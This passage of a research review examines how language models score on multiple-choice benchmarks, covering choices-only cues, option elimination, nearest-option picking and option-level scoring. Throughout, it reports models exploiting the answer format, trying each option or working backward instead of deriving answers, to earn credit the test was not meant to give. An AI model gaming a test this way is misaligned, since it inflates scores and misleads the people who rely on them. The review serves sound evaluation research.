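- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

They argue that only the last of these bypasses the knowledge the question is meant to test. The other strategies appeared more often in the traces. When a model guessed the hidden question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

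The contrast between 83% and 9% is hard to interpret because a model that guesses the right question will usually find the right answer, but a model that first settles on the right answer, for whatever reason, will also tend to guess a question that fits it. In one trace, the model arrives at the correct question by looking for the odd one out among oil, coal, trees and aluminium. It considers trees (the only renewable resource) and aluminium (the only metal), and settles on trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" sounds like a common school question. Trying to guess the question did not by itself predict success on either benchmark.

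The traces may also leave out what determined the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several tests for this. In one, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time. In another, they planted oddities in 42 questions, such as a duplicated option or the word "banana", and the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. These checks show that the traces fit the answers and don't hide obvious cues, but they can't rule out a subtler influence, such as the length of an option. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

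Balepur and colleagues' best example of a harmful cue is an ARC question that asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. They repaired the question by replacing the car engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel but doesn't stand out. Gemini then picked the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other objects all heat or preserve things.

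The repair follows a standard exam-writing rule that the options should be alike in content. But one option still stands out, at least to Gemini, and it is now a wrong answer. That is enough to lower choices-only accuracy on this question. Finding out whether the original cue had inflated ordinary scores would require repairing many questions this way and testing them with their stems restored.

To distinguish using a cue from guessing the question, *BenchMarker* flags a shortcut only if a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet finds the right option without the stem and the question they infer doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, this rule cuts the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. It probably misses some shortcuts there, because TruthfulQA's options are often full sentences that mention their subject. A model can easily guess the question from them and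 still choose between the options by their wording.

Guessing the question from the options can't raise an ordinary multiple-choice score, because the model can already read the question. Whether such guessing takes skill therefore matters little for the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores. Shallow cues in the options can raise a multiple-choice score, and so can ruling out options that are false regardless of the question. Ruling out false options is a real skill, but free-response questions have no options to rule out.

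### A cue can exist without being used

Lin and Singh's students could see the pattern in the friction options, but 42% of them still chose 16,308 N. High choices-only accuracy shows that the options contain usable information, but a model that can also read the stem may not use it either.

Two open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 2 32B, clearly use the opening text of HellaSwag questions. Chizhov and colleagues removed this text or replaced it with filler, found that about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same, and concluded that the text doesn't contribute to the task. But a model that reads the text properly will often give the same answer as one that relies on cues in the options, since both tend to be right. The more informative questions are those a model gets wrong when it sees only the options. In their results, Qwen got 30% of questions wrong this way when shown all the options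 at once. With the text restored, it answered 83% of those questions correctly. The rate for OLMo was 82%.

A stronger test changes the stem so that the cue suggests a wrong answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, against 91% for a model given both. The researchers rewrote the first sentence of examples with such cues so that the correct label changed and a model relying on the cue would usually be wrong. The model given both sentences was right on 76 to 90% of the rewritten examples for five of the six kinds of change. On the sixth, from "neither" to "follows", it was right on only 42%, so it may have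 relied on the cue there.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the idea to multiple-choice tests. They searched six commonsense and science benchmarks for pairs of questions whose correct answers could serve as each other's distractors. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers. A model that ignores the stem and always prefers the same option gets exactly one of the two right. On 820 such questions, 12 models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original benchmarks. Kendall's tau was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed places.

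This is good evidence that no model owed its high rank to cues. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because cues that helped every model about equally would not have changed the order. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are also old. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) ran similar tests on a wider range of tasks and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on cues in part of it, depending on the task and the data.

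The more recent *BenchMarker* compares scores on questions flagged for shortcuts with scores on the rest. Models should do better on the flagged questions if they exploit shortcuts when they can read the stem. Ten models averaged 77% on both groups. On TruthfulQA they did much worse on the flagged questions, at 60% against 78%. SuperGPQA was the main exception, where they did better on the flagged questions, at 53% against 47%. Flagged questions may be harder or easier for other reasons, but SuperGPQA also looks suspicious in Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's data. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well on it without the stems as with them when they did not use reasoning, though reasoning widened the gap noticeably.

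Changing a cue while leaving the stem and the correct answer alone would directly test whether models use it. In the nitrogen question, a researcher could write "0 J/K" instead of "0". If models that can read the stem became less accurate after many such edits, they must have been using the cues. Researchers could also compare the format gap on questions that a choices-only classifier solves with the gap on questions that it doesn't. If leaked cues cause much of the gap, it should be clearly larger on the first set. Researchers can also withhold the options until a model has finished its work, as Piercy and colleagues do with video questions, to separate how much the options help it find an answer from how much they help it choose one.

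## How reasoning models use the options while solving

Visible options can raise a score even if their wording doesn't give the answer away, because a solver, especially a reasoning model, can use them while working on the problem.

### One question and four uses for its options

Suppose an exam asks how deep a well is if someone drops a stone and hears the splash 3.0 seconds later. The exam gives the acceleration due to gravity as 9.8 m/s² and the speed of sound as 340 m/s. The options are 15, 41, 44 and 88 m.

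The stone takes √(2h/9.8) seconds to fall h metres, and the sound takes h/340 seconds to come back up, so

√(2h/9.8) + h/340 = 3.0

Without options, a student has to turn this into a quadratic equation and solve it, which gives 40.7 m. With options, the student still needs the right equation but can skip the algebra and plug in each depth. The four depths give 1.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 4.5 seconds, so the answer is 41 m.

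Elimination takes even less work. A stone falls 44 m in 3.0 seconds, and the well must be shallower than that because the sound takes some of that time to travel back up. That rules out 44 and 88 m. The sound needs only about a tenth of a second, so 15 m is far too shallow. A student who rules out only 44 and 88 m can still guess between the other two.

The list of options also helps after a mistake. A student who counts the sound's journey twice gets 38 m, which is not on the list. They may pick 41 m because it is the nearest option and get full marks despite the error, or they may check their working and find the mistake. Without options, 38 m looks like a reasonable depth. A student who forgets about the sound gets 44 m, which is on the list, so they have no such reason to check.

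### What models do with the options in view

In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) found models trying each option on a microeconomics benchmark. One question asks how much extra capital a wallet maker should invest to maximise profit, and the options are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. The intended method is to write profit as a function of investment and use calculus to find the maximum. GPT-4o instead calculated the profit for each option and picked the most profitable, 0.44, which is correct. The researchers spot-checked correct answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on profit maximisation, and all of them relied on this method. They say it is common among human test takers too, but give no figures for people.

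Even with this method, the models did poorly on these questions. GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it could see the options from the start and 27.1% when it had to reason before seeing them, while guessing would score 25%. By the guessing formula, these scores correspond to knowing the answers to about 11% and 3% of the questions. Trying each option still requires a correct profit function and correct arithmetic. Some of the correct answers in the spot check were probably luck.

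Options can also show roughly how large the answer should be. In another set of questions, the answer is the total demand of a large number of consumers. Models correctly multiplied one consumer's demand by the number of consumers when the options were visible, but often left out this step when the options were hidden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% on questions with five-digit answers to 72% on questions with six-digit answers. Raman and colleagues suggest that large numbers in the options make models more likely to calculate the total. This is plausible, but the questions may also have differed in other ways.

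Other uses of the options are more like checking. Balepur and colleagues also read traces that models wrote with the question visible. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and noted what the options had in common. Shallow cues normally appeared only after a model had solved the question, and a cue that only confirms an existing answer doesn't raise the model's score. For example, a model answering a question about a turtle's speed remarked that some of the speeds were too fast to be plausible.

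### Reasoning before, after and without the options

The economics results led to a broader study, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, in which Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 25 models on 15 benchmarks. The summary published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports 27 models and 15 benchmarks, with the same main conclusion. It doesn't give the size of the gap, so the detailed numbers below come from the 2025 preprint.

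Some of the benchmarks were originally multiple choice, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Others were free response, such as school and competition mathematics and predicting a short program's output. Raman and colleagues presented the questions in both forms where they could. For most of the free-response sets, the distractors were wrong answers that other models had given to the same questions.

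The main formats differ in when the model sees the options:

| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options first | Sees the question and options, reasons, then picks a letter |
| No options | Sees the question, reasons, then writes an answer |
| Reasoning first | Sees the question and reasons, then sees the options and picks a letter at once |
| Reasoning twice | Sees the question and reasons, then sees the options and reasons again before picking |
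| Options only | Sees the options without the question, reasons, then picks a letter |

Raman and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice scores were still a good proxy for free-response performance if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-response level. Benchmarks normally show the question and options together, so the second result applies to most published multiple-choice scores of reasoning models.

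The first result is harder to apply to reasoning models, because most of them can't pick a letter without reasoning again. These models took the test in the "reasoning twice" format, which still lets them try the options or eliminate some. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose reasoning can be switched off for the second step. The evidence that reasoning before seeing the options solves the problem comes from the Qwen3 models and from models that reason only when prompted to.

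Some models also had trouble choosing the option that matched their own answer. The rate of writing the right answer and then picking the wrong letter ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen's rate is so high that it suggests trouble with the instructions more than with the questions. To allow for such failures, Raman and colleagues counted a question as solved if either the written answer or the chosen letter was right. This is sensible, but it builds in some agreement between the combined score and the free-response score, because the combined score can never be lower.

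### A formula for exploitation

Raman and colleagues call the use of information in the options "exploitation". To estimate it, they take a model's free-response score, add what blind guessing would earn on the remaining questions, and subtract the total from the multiple-choice score. If C is accuracy with the options first, F is free-response accuracy and k is the number of options,

exploitation = C − [F + (1 − F)/k]

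Suppose a model scores 60% without options and 90% with four options. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer without options, its expected score with them would be 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70%, which is 20 points below its actual score.

Those 20 points could come from knowing some physics rather than from tricks. Without options, the model missed 40 questions in every 100, and with options it got 30 of those right. If it knew enough to rule out all three distractors on 20 of the 40 and two distractors on the other 20, it would get 20 right for certain and about 10 more by guessing, which would bring its score to 90%. A student who rules out 44 and 88 m for the well because sound takes time is using physics, but the formula counts the benefit as exploitation because it measures how much the options help beyond blind guessing, whatever the reason.

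A model's exploitation score also depends on how much room it has to improve. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options first, so they differed mainly in their free-response scores. If two models both score 92% with four options, but one scores 77% without them and the other 60%, their exploitation scores are about 9 and 22 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so its exploitation score could be at most 17 points.

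This explains two findings that seem to conflict. Across all the models, the largest and most capable had the largest gaps, partly because difficult distractors misled many of the small ones. But among reasoning models, size did not predict exploitation, and the three highest exploitation scores belonged to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Those three had caught up with larger models only when the options were shown, so a buyer comparing reasoning models by multiple-choice scores would have missed much of the difference between them.

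A second formula tries to separate the benefit of using the options together with the question from the benefit of the options alone:

(C − O) − (S − 1/k)

O is choices-only accuracy, and S is the combined score from the reasoning-first format, which counts a question as solved if either answer was right. If C = 90%, O = 35% and S = 65%, and each question has four options (a 25% chance score), the result is (90 − 35) − (65 − 25) = 15 points. All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive value, and the Qwen3 models had higher values than any non-reasoning model.

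This formula probably underestimates the benefit. In the example, the model scores 10 points above chance from the options alone, and the formula subtracts all 10. But some of those points come from questions that the model could solve anyway. If its choices-only success were spread evenly, only 3 or 4 of the 10 points would come from the 35% of questions that it couldn't solve in the reasoning-first format.

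### How much of the gap comes from grading

The preprint reports that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options first, and that the difference was even larger for reasoning models. Another version of the preprint gives 20 to 30 points. Both ranges are above the average drops of 15 to 17 points that Chen and Suzgun's group found in 2026 with language models grading the free responses.

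Part of the difference may come from the grading, because Raman and colleagues graded free responses with a program. For a numerical answer, the program rounds the reference answer to the precision of the model's answer and requires an exact match. The published code is stricter than intended because it converts whole numbers to decimals, so 41 becomes 41.0. If the reference answer to the well question were 40.7 m, the program would reject a model's answer of 41 m, even though the model would easily pick 41 m from the list.

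Picking the nearest option accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right when shown the options first and wrong without them, or about 8 points of a 35-point gap. A rounded answer that the program rejected would usually fall within this 23%, since the model would pick the option nearest to it. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. The 23% may not include answers rejected for their wording or notation, and counting those would require a language model or a person to regrade the free responses.

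Weaker models relied on the nearest option much more. The share was 21% for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model and 24% for Llama 3 70B, but 57% for Qwen2.5 7B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B. In the earlier economics study, nearest-option choices explained most of the difference between the reasoning-first and free-response scores in almost every case. On numerical questions, making a model reason before it sees the options prevents it from trying each one, but it can still calculate a wrong number and then pick the correct option because it is the nearest.

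*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also found a large gap, with much looser grading. Models were given the same 670 calculation problems in two forms, picking from four options in one and writing code to calculate the answer in the other. A calculated answer counted as correct if it was within 20% of the reference. In one check, the gap was still 12 to 27 points after correcting for guessing.

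On problems where the code gave a badly wrong answer, the model often reached the same wrong value with the options in view and then picked the nearest one. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list but chose an option anyway instead of rechecking its working. A few of the 12 to 27 points may have other causes. Writing a working program is a separate task, and some problems ask for several quantities, all of which the code had to get right to earn the same credit as one correct letter.

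### When "none of the above" is correct

Removing the correct answer from some of the option lists can discourage elimination and nearest-option choices. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". The new option replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the four-option questions and a distractor in the rest, so a model that always picks it scores 25%, the same as by guessing.

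A model that has worked out the answer should choose "no other option" when that answer is not listed. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model did so in 58% of such cases and picked a wrong answer from the list in the other 42%. It wrongly chose "no other option" in only 6% of cases where the right answer was listed.

With the new option on the list, reasoning models' accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points, and smaller models lost the most. These are large drops, because the right answer is missing from only a quarter of the four-option questions. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, a 15-point drop overall would mean a 60-point drop on that quarter.

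A wrong choice in this test doesn't always mean that the model was eliminating options, because some models seem biased against picking "none of the above". In the economics study, o1-preview picked it for 78% of the questions with no correct answer listed, GPT-4o for 70%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 44% and Claude 3 Haiku for 5%. Random guessing would give 25%, so Haiku must have been biased against the option.

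In contrast, when reasoning models saw only the options, they picked "no other option" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for non-reasoning models, and often reasoned as if the test were a trick question. The new option cut the reasoning models' lead in choices-only accuracy from 12.6 points to 5.3. Raman and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the models' tendency to pick the new option, so the drop is weak evidence that removing correct answers also removed the cues.

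### Do harder distractors help?

MMLU-Pro has ten options and harder distractors, so it should leave less to exploit than MMLU. Raman and colleagues compared the two in the options-only format, correcting scores for lucky guesses so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy.

Nearly all the non-reasoning models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU by this measure, but most still scored between 0.05 and 0.10. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models also tended to do worse on MMLU-Pro, but they still exploited it more than non-reasoning models exploited MMLU. The harder options therefore reduced choices-only success for most models, but the move to reasoning models increased it by more.

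On the same scale, the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options scored 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro, a less favourable result. MMLU-Pro's options seem to contain more cues than MMLU's, but ones that a model has to learn from examples and will mostly miss the first time it sees the test.

Neither comparison shows what harder distractors do when the question is visible, as it usually is. They should help against some uses of the options, but not all. Adding 38 m to the well question would catch a student who counts the sound's journey twice, because that wrong result would then be on the list. It would not stop a solver from trying each depth in the equation, since 38 m gives 2.9 seconds, which doesn't match the time in the question. Going from four options to ten makes that method slower, but a reasoning model can easily do a few more lines of arithmetic.

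### Results from other models

Later studies have mostly tested parts of this account, and they found smaller effects.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) compared reasoning with the options in view and reasoning before seeing them, on 1,140 MMLU questions. With the options in view, accuracy was 3.3 points higher for GPT-4.1 mini, 4.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and 6.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models is a reasoning model, and the study has no free-response scores, so it doesn't test the larger gaps directly. Some of the difference also comes from 78 questions that had an option such as "all of the above", which nobody can produce without seeing the list.

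*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested questions about what one character in a story thinks another believes. Without options, Gemma 4 31B got 33% right and Qwen3-32B got 25%. With seven options, one of which was "I don't know", they got 45% and 37%. Blind guessing explains almost all of this gain, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent with elimination. If the models never picked "I don't know" and guessed among the other six options on the questions they got wrong without options, their expected scores would be 44% and 37.5%.

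*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that removing the options from another set of questions about characters' beliefs substantially improved the scores of reasoning models, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the options were shown, reasoning models often stopped working through the story and looked for reasons to support one option or another. Removing the options also removes the points that come from lucky guesses, so the gains in score understate the improvement. Trying each option works well when the solver can check it against an equation, but a story about beliefs offers no such check, and a model can usually find some reason to support a wrong answer.

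Reasoning also doesn't guarantee success from the options alone. In the preprint, every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model in the options-only format. But on 400 legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), DeepSeek R1 scored 23% without the questions, about chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34% both with and without extended thinking, and 39% when prompted to work step by step.

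### Working backward without options

Models also guess and check answers when they have no options. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied science and mathematics problems graded only on the final answer. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found a set of six that matched. Its answer was right, but it skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

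Ren and colleagues estimate that such shortcuts produced between 8% and 44% of the correct answers of the models they tested. GPT-5.5 got 48% of the problems right, but only 38% with a proper derivation. The language models used to judge the solutions caught only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified, so the true rates are probably higher. In physics, the most common shortcut was to recall or guess the form of a formula instead of deriving it.

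Raman and colleagues count elimination as exploitation, while Ren and colleagues explicitly allow a solver to eliminate listed options. Whether elimination should count as exploitation depends on what the test is for. An economics teacher who wants to know whether students can derive a maximum should object to trying all four answers, but an employer who only needs the right investment probably shouldn't. Some of a free-response score also comes from working backward, so the format gap can understate how much working backward contributes to a model's multiple-choice score.

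## Whether the wrong options capture the mistakes models make

Multiple-choice questions can replace free-response questions if the wrong options list the mistakes that test takers actually make. Lin and Singh's options did this well for students, whose wrong free responses mostly matched a listed option. For the options to work as well for language models, most of the models' wrong free responses would have to match a wrong option. A model that picks a wrong option would also have to make the corresponding mistake when given no options.

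Models often don't meet this last requirement. Raman and colleagues report in the summary of their ICML 2026 paper that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its mistake. The summary gives no rate, and their 2025 preprint doesn't include the analysis, so the size of the problem is unclear.

In the question about the depth of a well, a solver who subtracts the sound's travel time instead of adding it gets 48 m, which is not among the options of 15, 41, 44 and 88 m. If the solver picks the nearest option, 44 m, a teacher who sees only that choice would wrongly conclude that the solver forgot about the sound, because 44 m is the answer when its travel time is ignored. Some wrong choices don't come from a wrong solution, since several models in the preprint often wrote the right answer and then picked the wrong letter.

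### Options written for students

Most wrong options in exam questions reflect mistakes that students make or that a teacher expects them to make. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared models' wrong choices with students' on 3,202 questions, 636 of them in physics. When models saw the options and chose a wrong one, they picked the students' most common wrong option 49 to 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

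That match is closer than it sounds, because students don't always pick the most common wrong option either. Of the students in Lin and Singh's multiple-choice class who answered wrongly, 65% chose the most common wrong option on the friction question and 40% on the roller-coaster question.

The match fell to between 39% and 44% when the models scored each answer separately instead of choosing from the list. Scoring answers separately is closer to free response because the model doesn't compare the options. The lower match suggests that the mistakes models make unprompted resemble students' mistakes only a little more than chance would predict. But the length and wording of an answer can also affect how a model scores it, which may explain some of the drop.

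### GPT-4 and GPT-4o on physics concept tests

Physics has many concept inventories, which are tests with unusually well-researched distractors. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 54 inventories as screenshots, in up to 35 languages, and submitted each screenshot three times. GPT-4o averaged 71.1% on the English versions. Its average was highest in thermodynamics (85.2%) and lowest in laboratory skills (35.0%).

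The model often repeated the same wrong answer. When it got a question wrong twice in three attempts, it picked the same wrong option both times in 66% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four distractors. When it was wrong all three times, it picked the same option every time in 53% of cases and three different options in 8%.

A simple model comes close to all three figures. Suppose GPT-4o has a favourite distractor on each question, which accounts for 80% of its wrong answers, and spreads the rest evenly over the other three. Two wrong answers would then match with a probability of

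0.8² + 3 × 0.067² = 0.65

Three wrong answers would be identical 51% of the time and all different 7% of the time. The typical question therefore seems to have one strong distractor for GPT-4o, as the friction question did for students.

Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o and students most often choose the same wrong options. Choosing one wrong option repeatedly also doesn't prove a stable misconception, because each screenshot showed the options in the same order. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested the effect of changing the order. A model called Jev answered 840 questions wrongly with the options in their original order. When the questions were presented eight times with the options reordered, it failed 1,079 of them at least once and chose 1,676 different wrong options, an average of about 1.6 per failed question. Jev could therefore answer consistently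 when the order was fixed and still choose several different wrong options for the same question when the order changed.

Images were another source of error. GPT-4o scored 81% on text-only questions and 79% on questions whose images were redundant, but 49% on questions that required reading the image. If it misreads a graph, it may pick a distractor written for students who read the graph correctly but misunderstand velocity, and its choice alone would not show which mistake it made. Tufino et al. (2026) describe a series of studies in which Polverini and colleagues gave a chatbot questions from an electricity and magnetism inventory many times and sorted its errors into types such as visual and reasoning errors. Sorting them this way requires the chatbot's explanations as well as its choices.

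Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, examined GPT-4's reasoning on the Force Concept Inventory, including cases where only the choice or only the reasoning was correct. They found that GPT-4 misunderstood the effect of friction and relied on impetus theory, the mistaken idea that a moving object carries a force that keeps it going. Students make the same mistake, and the inventory includes it among the wrong options. Tufino et al. also cite Wheeler and Scherr's observation that a chatbot's wrong answers often resembled common student misconceptions.

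On simple mechanics, distractors written for students seem to have captured some of GPT-4's real mistakes, but the evidence is limited. Tufino et al. report that GPT-4 scored above 80% on the inventory, so it got at most five of the 30 questions wrong. Its explanations are not free responses, because it wrote them after seeing the options. Kortemeyer and colleagues skipped the few free-response questions in their inventories, so their study doesn't provide free responses either. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also much weaker than current models, whose remaining mistakes may be quite different.

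### Options written by software or taken from models

Lin and Singh found their distractors in a pilot study, and software can now do some of that work. *Misconception-Aware Prompting Can Generate Authentic Analytical Multiple-Choice Questions* describes using a language model to look for common errors in students' written answers and turn them into false statements for a multiple-choice question.

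For language models, the equivalent is to collect wrong answers from other models, as Raman and colleagues did with 60 open models. These are real mistakes, but a four-option question has room for only three of them. If models made ten mistakes equally often on a question, the three wrong options would cover 30% of their wrong answers. Lin and Singh could cover most of their students' wrong answers with four options or fewer because a few misconceptions were very common.

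A model can also write the distractors. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tested models on young children's nonverbal social behaviour. Some of its questions had one distractor written by an expert and two written by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. When models answered these questions wrongly, they chose the expert's distractor 22.1% of the time and each of Qwen's about 39% of the time. Qwen models chose the expert's distractor in 21.0% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.9% for other models, so they did not avoid distractors written by another Qwen model.

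Models evidently choose the generated distractors more often, but that doesn't mean they would give those answers to free-response questions. A model may also choose a distractor because the option is partly right, and the study did not establish that every option was valid.

People can also predict which wrong answers a model will rate highly. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Its question writers marked some distractors in advance as partially valid. On 346 questions, models rated these distractors as more likely than the correct answer about two-thirds of the time.

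Wrong choices seem to be more informative when the model is stronger. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, has distractors ranging from near matches to unrelated options. Gemma 3 27B chose the near matches far more often, with a gap of 16.2 percentage points on the Arabic questions. The much smaller Gemma 3 270M spread its errors evenly, much as guessing would. Models that missed the same question also tended to choose the same distractor.

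### Estimating credit from the answers themselves

If stronger and weaker test takers choose different distractors, a wrong answer is evidence of ability. Lin and Singh took the credit for each wrong option from a rubric. A statistical model can instead estimate from the answers which wrong options attract stronger test takers. The standard one is the nominal response model, which R. D. Bock published in 1972. It gives the probability that a test taker with ability θ chooses option k as

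P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options. The number cₖ measures how popular option k is among test takers of average ability, for whom θ = 0. The slope aₖ measures how its popularity changes as ability rises. Only the differences between options matter, because adding the same number to every aₖ or to every cₖ leaves the probabilities unchanged. By convention, the aₖ for each question add to zero, and so do the cₖ.

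Take a version of the friction question with three options and invented values:

- 8,460 N, the correct answer, has a = 1 and c = 0
- 16,308 N, the maximum static friction, has a = 0 and c = 0.5
- 18,120 N, the normal force, has a = −1 and c = −0.5

For a fairly strong student with θ = 1, the three exponentials are e¹ = 2.72, e^0.5 = 1.65 and e^−1.5 = 0.22. They add up to 4.59, so the student answers correctly with a probability of 2.72/4.59 = 59%. The same calculation for other students gives these rounded values:

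| Ability θ | 8,460 N (correct) | 16,308 N | 18,120 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| −1 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 0 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 1 | 59% | 36% | 5% |

A student at θ = −1 is about nine times as likely as one at θ = 1 to choose 18,120 N, but only 1.25 times as likely to choose 16,308 N. Right/wrong scoring gives both answers zero, but under Bock's model, choosing 18,120 N lowers a student's estimated ability much more than choosing 16,308 N does.

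Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows the estimate of θ. In Bock's model, it equals the variance of the options' slopes, weighted by the options' probabilities. For an average student in this example, it is 0.48 when we know which option the student chose and 0.34 when we know only whether the answer was right. Ten questions scored by option would therefore measure an average student about as precisely as 14 questions scored right or wrong.

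Smith and colleagues used Bock's model to rank physics students' wrong answers. The model's slopes describe who chooses an option, not how much correct physics it contains. If strong students often make a careless slip, the answer it leads to will get a high slope, even if weaker students who choose it misunderstand the topic completely. Like Lin and Singh's rubric weights, the slope gives everyone who picks the option the same credit.

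### Option-level scoring of language models

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied Bock's model to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability each model gave to every option letter when answering without reasoning first. They then adapted Bock's model to allow for language models that spread their probabilities more widely than others, are biased toward certain positions in the list, or default to a fixed pattern of guesses when a question is too hard for them.

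The adapted model correctly predicted which option a language model chose for 70.7% of the answers held out from the fitting. Bock's original model correctly predicted 67.0%, and the best model based only on whether answers were right or wrong correctly predicted 64.3%.

Fei and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to their own prompts. For the 48 models that appeared in both sets of results, the rank correlations were:

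| Measure of ability | Uses the choice of wrong option | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions right | No | 0.866 |
| Best model of right and wrong answers | No | 0.885 |
| Bock's model, fitted to the chosen options | Yes | 0.831 |
| Bock's model, fitted to the probabilities | Yes | 0.766 |
| Adapted model of Fei and colleagues | Yes | 0.920 |

The adapted model was the best at predicting how people would judge written answers. Bock's original model did worse at this than a count of right answers, even though it predicted multiple-choice answers better than any model that considers only whether answers are right or wrong. So a model can be better at predicting multiple-choice answers without being better at predicting how people will judge written ones.

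The table also makes it doubtful that the wrong options account for the 0.920. The improvement may come mostly from the adjustments for models' habits. One could test this by adding the same adjustments to a model that uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, and comparing the result with Arena. Fei and colleagues report how removing each adjustment affects the prediction of choices, but not how it affects the agreement with Arena.

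Agreement with Arena is also only indirect evidence about free responses. People vote on responses to prompts that often have no single right answer, and they may reward style as well as accuracy. A model could therefore rise in the Arena ranking without solving more physics problems.

Knowing which wrong option a model preferred increased the Fisher information per question by 101% on average, a figure that holds only if Bock's formula describes the models well. The effect on the ranking was small. Ability estimates based only on whether answers were right had a rank correlation of 0.979 with estimates that also used the choice of wrong option. Estimates based only on the wrong answers had a correlation of 0.943 with those same full estimates. Some of this high correlation may come from which questions a model got wrong rather than which wrong options it chose, since strong models mostly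 fail on hard questions.

The extra information is most useful for saving money by testing models on fewer questions. Fei and colleagues used 41 well-chosen questions to reproduce the ranking from the full set with a Kendall's tau of 0.85, which means about 92% of model pairs kept their order. But if the full multiple-choice test ranks some models wrongly, a shorter test that reproduces its ranking will too.

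### Other ways of scoring a choice

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) instead changes what the model has to do with the options. It compares ordinary right/wrong scoring with six schemes from education, on 1,000 questions sampled from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. It tests 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Scheme | What the model does | How it earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Picks an answer or abstains | Loses a fraction of a point for a wrong answer |
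| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Earns credit for each distractor, but nothing if it rules out the right answer |
| Elimination with penalties | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Gains for each distractor and loses a full point for ruling out the right answer |
| Confidence marking | Picks an answer and a confidence level from 1 to 3 | Gains or loses more at higher confidence |
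| Point allocation | Gives each option a probability | Earns more for putting a high probability on the right answer |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | Earns less with each attempt |

In the last scheme, a correct answer to a four-option question earns 1 point on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth. The scratch cards in Slepkov and Shiell's physics exams worked in much the same way.

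Negative marking and confidence marking ranked the models in nearly the same order as right/wrong scoring. The other four schemes changed the order more than rewording the instructions did, so they probably also measure something that right/wrong scoring doesn't. Answer-until-correct scoring often agreed best with Arena, and its advantage over right/wrong scoring was larger for technical prompts, such as mathematics, than for creative writing.

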